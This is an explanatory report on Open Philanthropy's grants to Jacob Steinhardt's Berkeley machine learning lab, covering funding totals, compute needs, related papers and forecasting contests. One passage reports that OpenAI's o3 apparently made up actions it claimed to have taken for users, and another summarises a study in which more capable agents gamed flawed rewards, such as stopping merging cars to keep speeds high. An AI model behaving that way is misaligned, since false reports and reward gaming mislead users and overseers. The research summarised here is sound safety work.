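# Open Philanthropy's funding of Jacob Steinhardt's research group at UC Berkeley

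## The funder, the research group and the list of grants

Between December 2019 and May 2025, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended five grants, totalling $5,296,157, to or for Jacob Steinhardt's machine learning group at the University of California, Berkeley. About 76% of the money ($4,031,174) was for compute, the processing power, mostly from graphics chips (GPUs), that researchers need to train and study AI models. The rest was for graduate students, running the lab and a course on forecasting. A further $100,000 went to the Forecasting Research Institute for a joint project with the group. Open Philanthropy has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025.

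All of these grants except the one for the course came under a programme on potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Much of that programme concerned alignment. Open Philanthropy staff described this in a 2021 call for applications, *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, as the problem of building AI systems that are more capable than their designers and still reliably try to do what the designers intended. Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, who wrote the background to the call, worried that such systems might develop goals nobody wanted and that humans could lose most or all influence over the future.

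### Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and, according to GiveWell (2017), became an independent organisation in June 2017. Good Ventures remained its main funder. For most of Open Philanthropy's history, its employees worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025).

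That arrangement is why Open Philanthropy writes that it "recommended" a grant. Its staff investigated a possible grant, decided on an amount and a purpose, and proposed it to Good Ventures or another donor, who supplied the money. Good Ventures therefore lists many of the same grants itself. In practice, Open Philanthropy largely chose whom to fund and is responsible for those choices.

The five Steinhardt grants are small by the funder's standards. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion, for causes ranging from malaria vaccines to farm animal welfare. The five grants come to about 0.13% of that.

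The new name reflects growing funding from donors other than Good Ventures. They gave over $100 million through the organisation in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 by mid-November. Its programmes have become funds that outside donors can join, and its AI work is now part of the Navigating Transformative AI Fund. Coefficient Giving kept its mission and its partnership with Good Ventures. For anyone tracing grants, the most important change is that each fund now has its own list, whereas Open Philanthropy had a single central database.

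### Steinhardt, the Berkeley group and Transluce

Steinhardt studied at MIT, earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford under Percy Liang and then worked as a researcher at OpenAI. He is an associate professor of statistics and of electrical engineering and computer sciences at Berkeley, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's profile *Jacob Steinhardt* (2025). He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research agenda for the field. *Jacob Steinhardt*, a profile from the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, also credits him with designing MMLU, a widely used benchmark (a fixed set of test questions used to score AI models).

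The group is the size of an ordinary academic lab. According to *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a 2022 survey of the field, it had nine PhD students and some postdoctoral researchers. Schmidt Sciences also backs the group. Its page *Jacob Steinhardt* lists him as a 2023 early career fellow of its AI2050 programme, with a project to build AI systems that discover and explain important facts about how other AI systems behave.

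That project is close to what Steinhardt now does outside the university. In October 2024 he and colleagues launched Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab of which he is chief executive. It builds open-source tools that companies, governments and independent testers can use to examine AI models. In *Transluce Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, an appeal on Manifund, a site where donors back individual projects, the lab reported that more than 25 organisations had used Docent, its software for analysing what AI agents did over many runs. Transluce staff also tested OpenAI's o3 model before release and found that it persistently made up actions it claimed to have taken for users.

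Transluce was seeking $11 million for the year, and about a fifth of its funding came from earned revenue. It is not a named recipient of any of the Berkeley grants. But the largest of those grants dates from seven months after Transluce launched, so the professor in charge of the lab has also had a nonprofit to run throughout that grant.

### Steinhardt's work for Open Philanthropy

Steinhardt also worked for Open Philanthropy, both before and while it funded his group. He was connected with it by August 2015, more than four years before the first grant. The connection appears in the heading of Coefficient Giving's *Jacob Steinhardt, Graduate Student in Artificial Intelligence, Stanford University and Science Advisor* (2015), a record of a conversation about computer security research that might matter once AI is much more capable. Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*, an undated profile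 of a former fellow, lists him as technical advisor to the Open Philanthropy Project at a time when he was already an assistant professor at Berkeley.

The clearest overlap dates from the autumn of 2021, when the group held both the 2019 research grant and the grant for the course. On 28 October, abergal (2021) posted Open Philanthropy's call for alignment proposals, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*. It had four research directions, and applicants could ask for up to $1 million over two years. Steinhardt wrote the text for one direction, *Measuring and forecasting risks*, with input from Beth Barnes. In a companion essay, *Measuring and forecasting risks from AI*, he wrote that he had done this "as part of my work for Open Philanthropy" and that the area could absorb $10 million or more in good research projects.

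Steinhardt does not seem to have received funding through that call himself. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* does not list him among the recipients. The two recipients listed under his research direction are David McAllester and Michael Wellman. The list may be incomplete, since it begins with "recipients include".

It is harder to tell how the advisory work affected the grants to Steinhardt's own group. Open Philanthropy named Daniel Dewey, a member of its staff, as the grant investigator for the 2019 grant, so someone other than Steinhardt examined the proposal. The grant page does not disclose that Steinhardt had been an adviser. A funder that has worked with a researcher for years knows his judgement better than it could from an application, and that may be a good reason to fund him. But an outsider would want to see that tie disclosed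 on the page, along with who made the decision. The Schmidt Sciences profile describes Steinhardt's work for Open Philanthropy in the past tense. When that work ended and whether it was paid are not public.

### The five grants

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Length | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | UC Berkeley | $1,111,000 | 3 years | Research led by Steinhardt, with money for students |
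| August 2021 | UC Berkeley | $53,983 | 2 years | Developing a course on forecasting |
| March 2022 | Hofvarpnir Studios | $1,443,540 | 3 years | Creating and maintaining a compute cluster for the lab |
| November 2022 | Jacob Steinhardt | $100,000 | Not stated | Operational support for the lab |
| May 2025 | UC Berkeley | $2,587,634 | 3 years | Buying compute for the lab |
| **Total** | | **$5,296,157** | | |

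This total excludes the $100,000 grant to the Forecasting Research Institute because the institute, not the group, received it. Open Philanthropy said the grant was for a collaboration with Steinhardt's lab on a benchmark that tests how well large language models forecast. Including it would bring the total to $5,396,157.

Only $3,752,617 of the money, about 71%, went to the university. The $100,000 for operations went to Steinhardt by name, and the 2022 compute money went to Hofvarpnir Studios, an outside organisation that was to set up and maintain the machines. According to Good Ventures' *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research*, researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), a separate AI safety centre at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, would use the cluster too. The group's total is therefore a little too high, and the 76% for compute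 includes some that other people used. There is no public record of how the machine time was divided.

The course grant, which makes up 1% of the total, differs from the others. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Course Development Support (Jacob Steinhardt)*, it was part of a general offer in which Open Philanthropy invited academics to apply for funding to develop courses on a range of topics relevant to its grantmaking.

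If each grant started in the month it was awarded, the money for students ran out around the end of 2022, just after the operational grant arrived. The first compute grant would have ended in March 2025, two months before the second began. The second should last until about May 2028 and is the only grant with a stated term that is still running. Compute has therefore had nearly continuous support since 2022, but the published list has no second grant specifically for students.

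No newer grant has come to light that would change these totals. In November 2025, Open Philanthropy's list of grants to UC Berkeley still showed the compute grant as the latest award to Steinhardt's lab. The only grant above it was for water chlorination devices. The list would not include another payment made through an outside organisation, as with Hofvarpnir.

### Gaps in the public record

Open Philanthropy stopped writing at length about most of its grants in September 2016. Its *Why we don't write in detail about every grant* notes the change and points to the staff time that clear writing takes. All five Steinhardt grants came later, and their descriptions are two or three sentences each. Even the description of the largest, Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*, doesn't say what hardware or cloud service the $2,587,634 would buy, what the group had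 done with the previous cluster, or why this lab needed the money more than another.

The descriptions are not independent accounts either. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, the communications team drafted them, the grant investigator approved them, and the grantee sometimes had a chance to suggest changes. Berkeley staff reviewed the page for the 2019 grant before it was published. The summary pages ended in mid-2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, leaving even less to read since then. Entries in the fund databases usually appear within a few months of a grant, and some cover several similar grants.

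The amounts can also change. In 2022, Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* listed the total for awards from the alignment call as $14,459,002. After an update in May 2025, Good Ventures lists it as $16,604,737, which is 15% more. None of the Steinhardt pages has a revision notice, but their figures are for money awarded, not money the group has spent.

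A published grant can also be hard to find. In 2023 Open Philanthropy stopped naming the recipients of most grants to individuals, and it removed some names from older pages. Four people listed without an institution in the 2022 version of the alignment awards are missing from the later version, which is consistent with that policy. Steinhardt is still named as the recipient of his $100,000 grant, but a later grant to him personally, or to one of his students, might appear without a name. Open Philanthropy does not publish a few grants because of safety, privacy or likely harm to the work, though these reasons seem unlikely to apply to a machine learning lab in California.

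Contracts are the bigger gap, because Open Philanthropy only occasionally published its agreements with contractors. If it paid Steinhardt for his advice or for writing part of the 2021 call, the payment was probably a contract or a salary, and would not be included in the $5,296,157.

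## Grants for students, running costs and computers

### Students

The 2019 grant paid for students. Open Philanthropy named robustness, value learning and aggregating preferences as topics for them to work on, but also allowed other areas of machine learning.

Robustness means how well a model keeps working when its inputs differ from its training data, or when someone chooses them to make it fail. A system trained on photographs of roads in daylight may do badly in snow, with no sign that its outputs are unreliable. Value learning is research on having AI systems infer what people want from their behaviour or judgements. This is hard partly because people's behaviour doesn't always reflect what they want. For example, someone who scrolls through their phone at 2 a.m. may wish they were asleep.

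Aggregating preferences is the problem of deciding what a system should do when it serves many people who disagree. Suppose Ann ranks three policies A, B, C, while Ben ranks them B, C, A and Cal ranks them C, A, B. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting gives no winner, and a system that knew exactly what each person wanted would still have to choose.

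Open Philanthropy did not explain why it funded students, but the way American universities pay for research suggests a reason. A university normally pays a professor's salary for the teaching year, while the professor has to find money for doctoral students. Students without a grant or fellowship usually teach to earn a living, which leaves less time for research. Money for students therefore buys either more research time or more students. The loose wording also let Steinhardt move students to new topics as the field changed, which a grant for one defined project might not have allowed.

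The grant came to about $370,000 a year, roughly enough to support between six and seven students at the rates of another University of California campus. UC Santa Cruz's *Graduate Student Researcher (GSR) Fees, Health Insurance, Non-Resident Tuition, & Salaries* lists pay of $2,880 a month in 2024–25 for a half-time researcher on the first pay level, and fees and health insurance of about $7,223 a quarter. Twelve months of pay plus fees and insurance for three academic quarters come to about $56,000 per student.

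Several things could move that number:

- Students from outside California cost another $5,034 a quarter, which would bring the number down to about five. But according to UC Irvine's *Graduate Student Fees and Tuition Remission*, university policy waives this charge for eligible doctoral students for three years once they advance to candidacy, the stage at which they mainly write their dissertations.
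- Universities add overhead to research grants to pay for buildings and administration. UC Irvine does not charge it on student fees. If Berkeley charged 50% on pay alone (an assumption, since the rate for this grant is not public), the grant would again cover about five students.
- The grant ran in earlier and cheaper years. In the autumn of 2022, fees and insurance at UC Santa Cruz were about $900 a quarter lower than two years later.
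- Computer science students at Berkeley may have been on a higher pay level.

A reasonable guess is that the grant could have paid for five to seven students, more than half of the nine PhD students in the group in 2022. Steinhardt may equally have divided it among all nine, with a smaller share for each.

### Running costs

In November 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $100,000 for "operational support". The public description includes no breakdown. In a university lab, the term usually covers non-research work and purchases that support research, such as a part-time administrator, help with hiring and visas, travel, software subscriptions and group retreats. Professors often do much of this work themselves. At the Santa Cruz rates, $100,000 would pay for a little less than two years of one student's time, so the grant would be good value if it freed a similar amount of Steinhardt's time.

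Lab support can cover a broad range of expenses. A grant for interns at CHAI covered research stipends, software and compute, all paid through an outside nonprofit, according to a copy of the grant description in Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*. The money for Steinhardt's lab also bypassed the university. That probably made it quicker to spend, since the university's hiring and purchasing rules wouldn't apply in the same way, but the university's accounts may not show where the money went.

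### Why the group needed its own compute

Much of the group's research involves retraining language models or reading their activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Companies that sell access to their best models rarely let customers see activations, so researchers download an open model and run it themselves. Storing a model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers set by training, takes about 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, more than the 80 gigabytes that an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, can hold. Training such a model takes several times as much memory.

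Universities have shared machines, but many people want to use them. Marlowe, a machine at Stanford, has 248 H100 GPUs for more than 190 research groups, according to Stanford's *From the lab*. An equal split would give each group about 1.3 GPUs. In practice, groups take turns, which works better for occasional large jobs than for a lab where several students run experiments every day.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, also gives safety researchers free access to a cluster of 256 A100s, the generation of GPUs before the H100, because many researchers outside industry can't afford to work with large models. But CAIS now accepts new outside applications only from people with Schmidt Sciences grants for AI safety research. Steinhardt's Schmidt Sciences fellowship might qualify, but his group would still have had to share the cluster with other labs and depend on CAIS's priorities.

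### The 2022 cluster and the 2025 grant

Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant of $1,443,540 provided the group with a machine, shared with CHAI, and an outside operator, Hofvarpnir Studios, to run it. The grant had to cover upkeep as well as computing power.

The 2025 grant went to the university instead. Good Ventures lists the intended users as Steinhardt, his graduate students and "UC Berkeley affiliates". The last category could include postdoctoral researchers, students in other labs and CHAI. It would not ordinarily include Transluce staff unless they also had a Berkeley position.

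Having an outside operator run the computers saves students from spending time repairing servers. Paying the university instead gives the lab more direct control, but someone at Berkeley must then run the machines or rent time from a cloud company. Overhead may influence whether the lab buys or rents, because American universities generally don't charge it on large equipment but often do on rented services.

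The 2025 grant is worth about $862,500 a year, 79% more than the $481,180 a year of the 2022 grant. The group's gain in computing power could be much greater, because GPUs have improved since 2022 and the earlier grant also had to pay for maintenance.

Suppose the group spent the whole 2025 grant on renting H100s that ran day and night, or 8,760 hours a year. According to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices* (2025), one H100 cost about $3 to $4 an hour at Amazon and Google in late 2025, and as little as $1.49 an hour at smaller companies.

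| Price per GPU-hour | One GPU for a year | GPUs running all year on $862,500 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.49 | $13,052 | 66 |
| $3.00 | $26,280 | 33 |
| $4.00 | $35,040 | 25 |

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rental prices had risen 40% by spring 2026. A 40% rise on the $3 price would cut the number from 33 to 23. A lab that bought its machines in 2025 instead of renting by the hour would have avoided the increase.

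Thirty-three H100s would be a lot for one professor's group. Stanford's *HAI Compute Cluster* describes a machine with 40, available to everyone affiliated with the university's institute for human-centred AI.

A recent paper from the group gives an example of what such a budget could pay for. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained models on one billion activations from a language model to learn what normal activations look like. Each training run used a single A100, and the longest took 5.6 days. Even at the faster H100's price of $3 an hour, that run would cost about $400.

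The error of these models fell steadily with more compute, and halving the gap between the error and its estimated minimum took about 60 times as much. A run with 60 times the compute of the longest one would take ten days on 33 GPUs and cost about $24,000. A lab on a small budget could afford the original study but would find it hard to follow up the most promising result. Most projects also involve many failed and exploratory runs that never appear in a paper.

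### Papers that name Open Philanthropy

Acknowledgements in research papers are the best public link between the grants and particular results. Steinhardt and his collaborators name Open Philanthropy in three papers, though in one they credit a fellowship rather than a grant to the lab.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studies what happens when an AI system pursues a flawed goal. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score called the reward. Designers often can't measure what they want, so they reward something similar. The researchers wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and playing an Atari game. They trained systems of different sizes on the flawed rewards, then scored them on the intended ones.

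In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the systems became more capable, and in four of those it fell suddenly. One traffic system had to keep average speed high, as a stand-in for short journeys. Small models let cars merge onto the motorway, but larger ones stopped the merging cars, which kept other traffic moving fast and left some passengers stuck on the slip road. The sudden falls matter for safety because someone watching smaller models would have had little warning of them.

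Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad systems by comparing their actions with a trusted system's. Each detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

The evidence comes from small simulations in which the researchers chose the flaws, so we can't infer from it how often this would happen in practice. The insulin case is also debatable. The larger model lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and this result counts as a failure only because the researchers made cost the true goal. The traffic results are more convincing, because few people would want cars to stand still on a slip road.

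The National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy both supported Steinhardt's part in this work. Open Philanthropy's support probably came from its 2019 grant, because the work is dated January 2022, which is within that grant's term and before the award for the cluster. But Pan was at Caltech and Bhatia had a JP Morgan fellowship, so the grant may not have paid a Berkeley student's wages in this case.

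The clearest link is in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025). Developers commonly train a chat model to imitate example answers, then adjust it using people's choices between pairs of answers. The paper is about what to do when the task is so hard that both the examples and the choices are unreliable.

A common method for the second step, direct preference optimisation (DPO), did badly in this situation. If DPO changed the model a lot, the model learned the mistakes in people's choices. If it changed the model only a little, the mistakes from the first step remained. The researchers instead used people's choices to repair the examples:

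1. Split the examples in half and train one model on each half.
2. Have each model write new answers for the half it did not see.
3. Ask the unreliable judge to choose between the old answer and the new one.
4. Replace old answers that lost, up to 15% of the examples in each round.
5. Train a fresh model on the improved set, and repeat.

The new method beat DPO in all four experiments that used a small language model in place of the unreliable human. The researchers then hired people to answer 1,000 instructions in only one or two minutes each, and other workers to compare answers in a minute or less. One writer, asked to explain a random forest (a machine learning method), described an unmapped wood, and a worker replaced this with a correct answer from the model. Over two rounds, the new method again improved the model more than DPO did.

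Human judgement was still necessary, even when it was poor. The model got worse when the researchers replaced examples without asking a judge. There are also reasons for caution. Workers accepted fewer of the model's answers in the later round, and a person in a hurry may make different mistakes from a person facing a problem they can't solve. The study tested only DPO, while some developers use more complex methods for the second step.

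This work needs a lot of compute because every round trains several models, and the largest had 70 billion parameters. The acknowledgements credit the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, "through funding provided to" Steinhardt, but don't identify a grant. The 2025 compute grant came four months too late to have funded the work, and the 2019 grant should have ended about two years before. The wording fits the $100,000 paid to Steinhardt by name better than it fits the cluster money, which went to Hofvarpnir. It could also refer to a payment that is not on the public list.

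The link is weaker for Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They asked whether researchers can find out what a language model "knows" from its activations, even when its answers are false. For each yes-no question, they gave the model both possible answers and recorded its activations. They then looked for a pattern in the activations that gave each answer a probability of being true, written *p*⁺ for "yes" and *p*⁻ for "no". Their method minimises

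(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second rules out the trivial solution of giving both answers 50%. Neither term uses the correct answers, so the method could in principle work on questions that no human can answer.

Across ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% when the researchers asked the models directly. A version trained with the correct answers reached 83.7%. When one model was given a prompt full of wrong answers, its accuracy under direct questioning fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method stayed above 80%. Burns and colleagues caution that the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, because models behaved much the same when the prompt contained right answers.

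The pattern also may not represent knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method first removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, their wording, and then assumes that the next most prominent difference is truth. That difference may be something else. The idea was influential, but the method improved accuracy only modestly and is not yet a dependable lie detector.

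Open Philanthropy's funding for this paper was a personal fellowship for Burns, separate from the lab's grants. The researchers also thank Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, for "resources" early in the project.

### Papers with no named funder

Other well-known work from the group can't be traced to the grants. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explained grokking, in which a small model first memorises its training examples and much later abruptly starts to get new examples right. Their model added numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours. They found that it did this by turning numbers into rotations around a circle, and that it had built this mechanism gradually, well before its test scores jumped.

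Nanda and colleagues name no funder. Nanda was an independent researcher who did most of the work, while Steinhardt helped with the writing and suggested how to frame the findings. The model they studied had only one layer, so the project needed little computing power. Luo and colleagues don't name a funder either, although their paper came out nine months after the 2025 compute grant.

None of these five papers mentions Hofvarpnir or the cluster by name. This is weak evidence about whether anyone used the cluster, because researchers often forget to credit machines and these are only a few of the group's papers. Still, most of the money went to compute, the part of the funding with the fewest visible results.

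### Where former students went

Some of the group's students went on to prominent jobs in AI safety. Collin Burns moved to OpenAI, where he was first author of a 2023 paper on training strong models with weak supervision. The label refinement work builds on that idea. Dan Hendrycks, whom Steinhardt co-advised, co-founded the Center for AI Safety. Jiahai Feng had left Berkeley by the time his paper with Luo appeared in February 2026, but the paper doesn't list his next employer.

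These careers can't be credited to the grants. Hendrycks began his doctorate before the first grant, and Burns had his own fellowship. Berkeley also attracts students who would probably have done well at another university or with another adviser. The papers are hard to attribute to the grants too, because Steinhardt also had federal money and an acknowledgement doesn't show which experiments would have gone ahead without Open Philanthropy.

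There is no public list of the students each grant paid for or of the projects that used the cluster. Either list would help narrow down what the grants achieved, but the answer would still depend on what Steinhardt would have done without them. If he would have taken three fewer students, the 2019 grant may have brought three more people into AI safety research. If he would have taken the same students and had them teach more, the grant gave them more time for research.

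## Grants and contracts for forecasting

Open Philanthropy also paid for forecasting work connected with the Steinhardt group: a university course, a set of predictions about AI progress, and a benchmark of how well language models predict events. The known payments total at most about $300,000, far less than the compute grants, but more of the results are public.

### The course

Open Philanthropy recommended the $53,983 course grant so that Steinhardt could develop a class on forecasting with Danny Hernandez, an AI researcher, and Yan Zhang, a mathematician. Steinhardt has pointed readers to his notes for the class for more on the methods that professional forecasters use. One method is to start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. Someone forecasting whether a new bridge will open on time would first ask what share of comparable bridges did, before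 looking at the details of this one. Other methods include extending past trends, combining the views of several experts and leaving room for surprises.

The money came from a standing call for course proposals. Open Philanthropy listed topics including AI alignment, engineered pandemics, effective altruism (using evidence to do as much good as possible with limited resources) and longtermism (giving significant weight to the long-term effects of our actions). Forecasting was not on the list, so the proposal probably fell under "other topics", which Open Philanthropy expected to fund less often.

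Teachers could spend the money on summer salaries, student assistants, guest speakers or time off from other teaching. A mid-career academic could expect roughly $30,000 to $50,000, so $53,983 for a course with three developers was not unusually generous. Open Philanthropy's general policy was to pay universities no more than 10% of direct costs in overhead. If it applied that policy to the 2019 grant for students, little of the money went to overhead, and the grant would have covered about six students at UC Santa Cruz's rates.

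Open Philanthropy hoped that teachers would give each course at least three times, but did not insist on it. It required a syllabus, enrolment figures, student evaluations and a half-page account of how the teaching went. It should therefore know how many people took the forecasting course and what they thought of it, but the public grant description does not include this information.

### How to pay for an honest forecast

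In 2021 the group commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Hypermind, a company that runs forecasting contests with cash rewards. *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (Steinhardt, 2021) describes six questions, two on geopolitics and four on AI capabilities, each with $5,000 in rewards. The capabilities questions each had deadlines on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the rewards were larger for later deadlines.

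Contests like this usually pay according to a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters do best on average by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. A common one is the Brier score, (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance:

| Forecast reported | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
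|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and reports *f*, the expected score is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest, and therefore best, when *f* equals *p*. Some other sensible-looking formulas reward exaggeration. If the penalty were simply the distance between the forecast and the outcome, a forecaster who believed the probability was 70% would have an expected penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

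The answers to the AI questions were numbers, so forecasters spread their probability over a range of possible results. A forecaster who chooses a narrow range earns a lot if it contains the result and little if it doesn't.

### Forecasts for MATH and MMLU

Of the four capability questions, the two about the MATH and MMLU benchmarks drew the most attention. MATH, which Steinhardt's group had created, consists of competition problems, and models have to produce the answer themselves. MMLU uses multiple-choice questions from school to postgraduate level. When the group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do.

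The best score on MATH was 6.9% when Hypermind's forecasters began forecasting. They predicted 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%, close to what they had expected for 2025. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far in the tails of the forecasters' distributions, so the forecasts were overconfident as well as too low. The forecasters did better on the other two questions. Progress on recognising actions in videos was a little faster than they expected, and progress on recognising images altered to fool the model was a little slower.

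The forecasters' error on MATH was so large partly because of luck. Google published the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on the day of the deadline. If Google had published it a day later, the best score at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. But this doesn't excuse them much, because they had thought such a jump very unlikely when it was about to happen.

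Hypermind's forecasters may also have been the wrong people for the task, or had poor tools. Hypermind's website limited how widely they could spread their probabilities on some questions. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought this limit might explain the error on MMLU but very probably not the one on MATH. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a good record and an interest in AI, to predict MATH scores for 2026 without any such limit. The 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast. Steinhardt had found even Hypermind's predictions surprisingly high.

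Hypermind's forecasters had mixed results the next year. The best MATH score by June 2023 was 69.6%, within the range of their updated predictions. They again missed badly on MMLU, where their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5% and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Steinhardt's own forecasts from that summer were better, with both results well inside his range. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, also did better than Hypermind's. Perhaps Hypermind's forecasters knew less about AI or had less reason to keep up with it.

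Neither benchmark is much use for comparing leading models now, because the best models had passed 90% on both by the end of 2024. The original forecast for June 2025 was only a little over 50% on MATH. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI systems also got full marks on the harder problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026.

### The dispute over who paid

The funding of these forecasts came up again in an argument about whether Open Philanthropy had misjudged AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the AI risk nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) that Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement had expected advanced AI too late and underestimated the chance that it would ruin humanity. He believed these views had controlled funding, and asked people to correct him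 before he wrote a fuller critique.

Part of the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* was about superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, they had expected slow AI progress. The question was whether their forecasts reflected what Open Philanthropy wanted to hear or whether nearly everyone got it wrong.

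One commenter thought nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. An Open Philanthropy report in 2020 had projected a billion-dollar training run by 2025, while the superforecasters predicted in 2022 that the largest run in 2024 would cost $35 million. The commenter argued that if the superforecasters had wanted to please the funder, they would have predicted faster progress. Steinhardt's own forecasts, which the commenter believed Open Philanthropy had not funded, were also far too low.

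Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He pointed to a contest in which Open Philanthropy had invited people to change its mind about AI. By his account, it gave all the money to entrants who argued for slower progress and lower risk. Forecasters might have learned from such signals that this was the kind of disagreement Open Philanthropy welcomed.

Steinhardt then corrected the commenter, saying that Open Philanthropy had funded his forecasts. He guessed that the main effect was that he used Hypermind rather than Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters. In hindsight, he thought Hypermind's forecasters "seemed not super good at AI questions", or hadn't tried very hard.

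The correction means Steinhardt's forecasts are not independent of Open Philanthropy, so they support the commenter's case less well. They still don't fit Yudkowsky's explanation. Hypermind's forecasters stood to earn more by getting the benchmark scores right than by pleasing a funder. Steinhardt, who knew the field and was advising Open Philanthropy, had expected even less progress on MATH than those forecasters did. That looks more like a common mistake than a response to incentives. But it covers only these six questions and is weak evidence of how Open Philanthropy chose its grants.

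### Which contract paid Hypermind

Someone in the discussion had searched Open Philanthropy's grants for Steinhardt's name and found nothing that fitted. Steinhardt's guess was that the funder had paid Hypermind directly. There are two candidates, both from March 2021:

- **$147,180.** Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* describes a contract "to support forecasts on AI development".
- **$121,124.** Open Philanthropy describes this as a contract for Hypermind to work with Metaculus on a forecasting tournament about hardware, benchmarks, research trends and economic impact.

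The larger contract is the more likely source of funding for Steinhardt's questions. The smaller one closely matches a different project, a set of Metaculus questions that also ran on Hypermind, while Steinhardt's questions had their own page on Hypermind's site, labelled "JSAI". But neither contract's description names Steinhardt or his group, so the source is uncertain. The rewards for his six questions totalled only $30,000, about a fifth of the larger contract. The rest may have paid for Hypermind's staff and website, or for other forecasts. Neither contract is part of the $5,296,157 in grants.

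### Were other forecasts any better?

The Metaculus forecasts show a similar pattern. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 of the 111 questions for Open Philanthropy. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. Across all the questions, these errors roughly cancelled out. Despite prize money, the forecasts were only narrowly better than chance and worse than usual for Metaculus.

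Prieto doubted that some of the other measures were very informative about AI. For example, the supercomputers in one set of questions mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the best have no GPUs. So the tournament is better evidence that people underestimated benchmark scores than that they overestimated AI's effects elsewhere.

Later forecasts came closer. The research group Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores at the end of 2025. Its results appear here beside Hypermind's first-year forecasts:

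| Benchmark | Deadline | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | June 2022 | 57.1% | about 68% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | End of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | End of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | End of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | End of 2025 | 62% | 82% |

The survey's median forecast was also nearly right on RE-Bench, which covers AI research tasks and uses a different scale. FrontierMath is the most interesting comparison with MATH, because the best score was only 2% when the survey opened. But OpenAI's o3 model soon raised it to 24%, and late respondents could take that into account.

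The survey respondents were also unlike Hypermind's forecasters. Most had some experience in AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Such a group would probably have done better on MATH in 2021 too, but might do worse in a year when progress slowed. The respondents were much less accurate about revenue, predicting a combined annualised $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

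### Teaching language models to forecast

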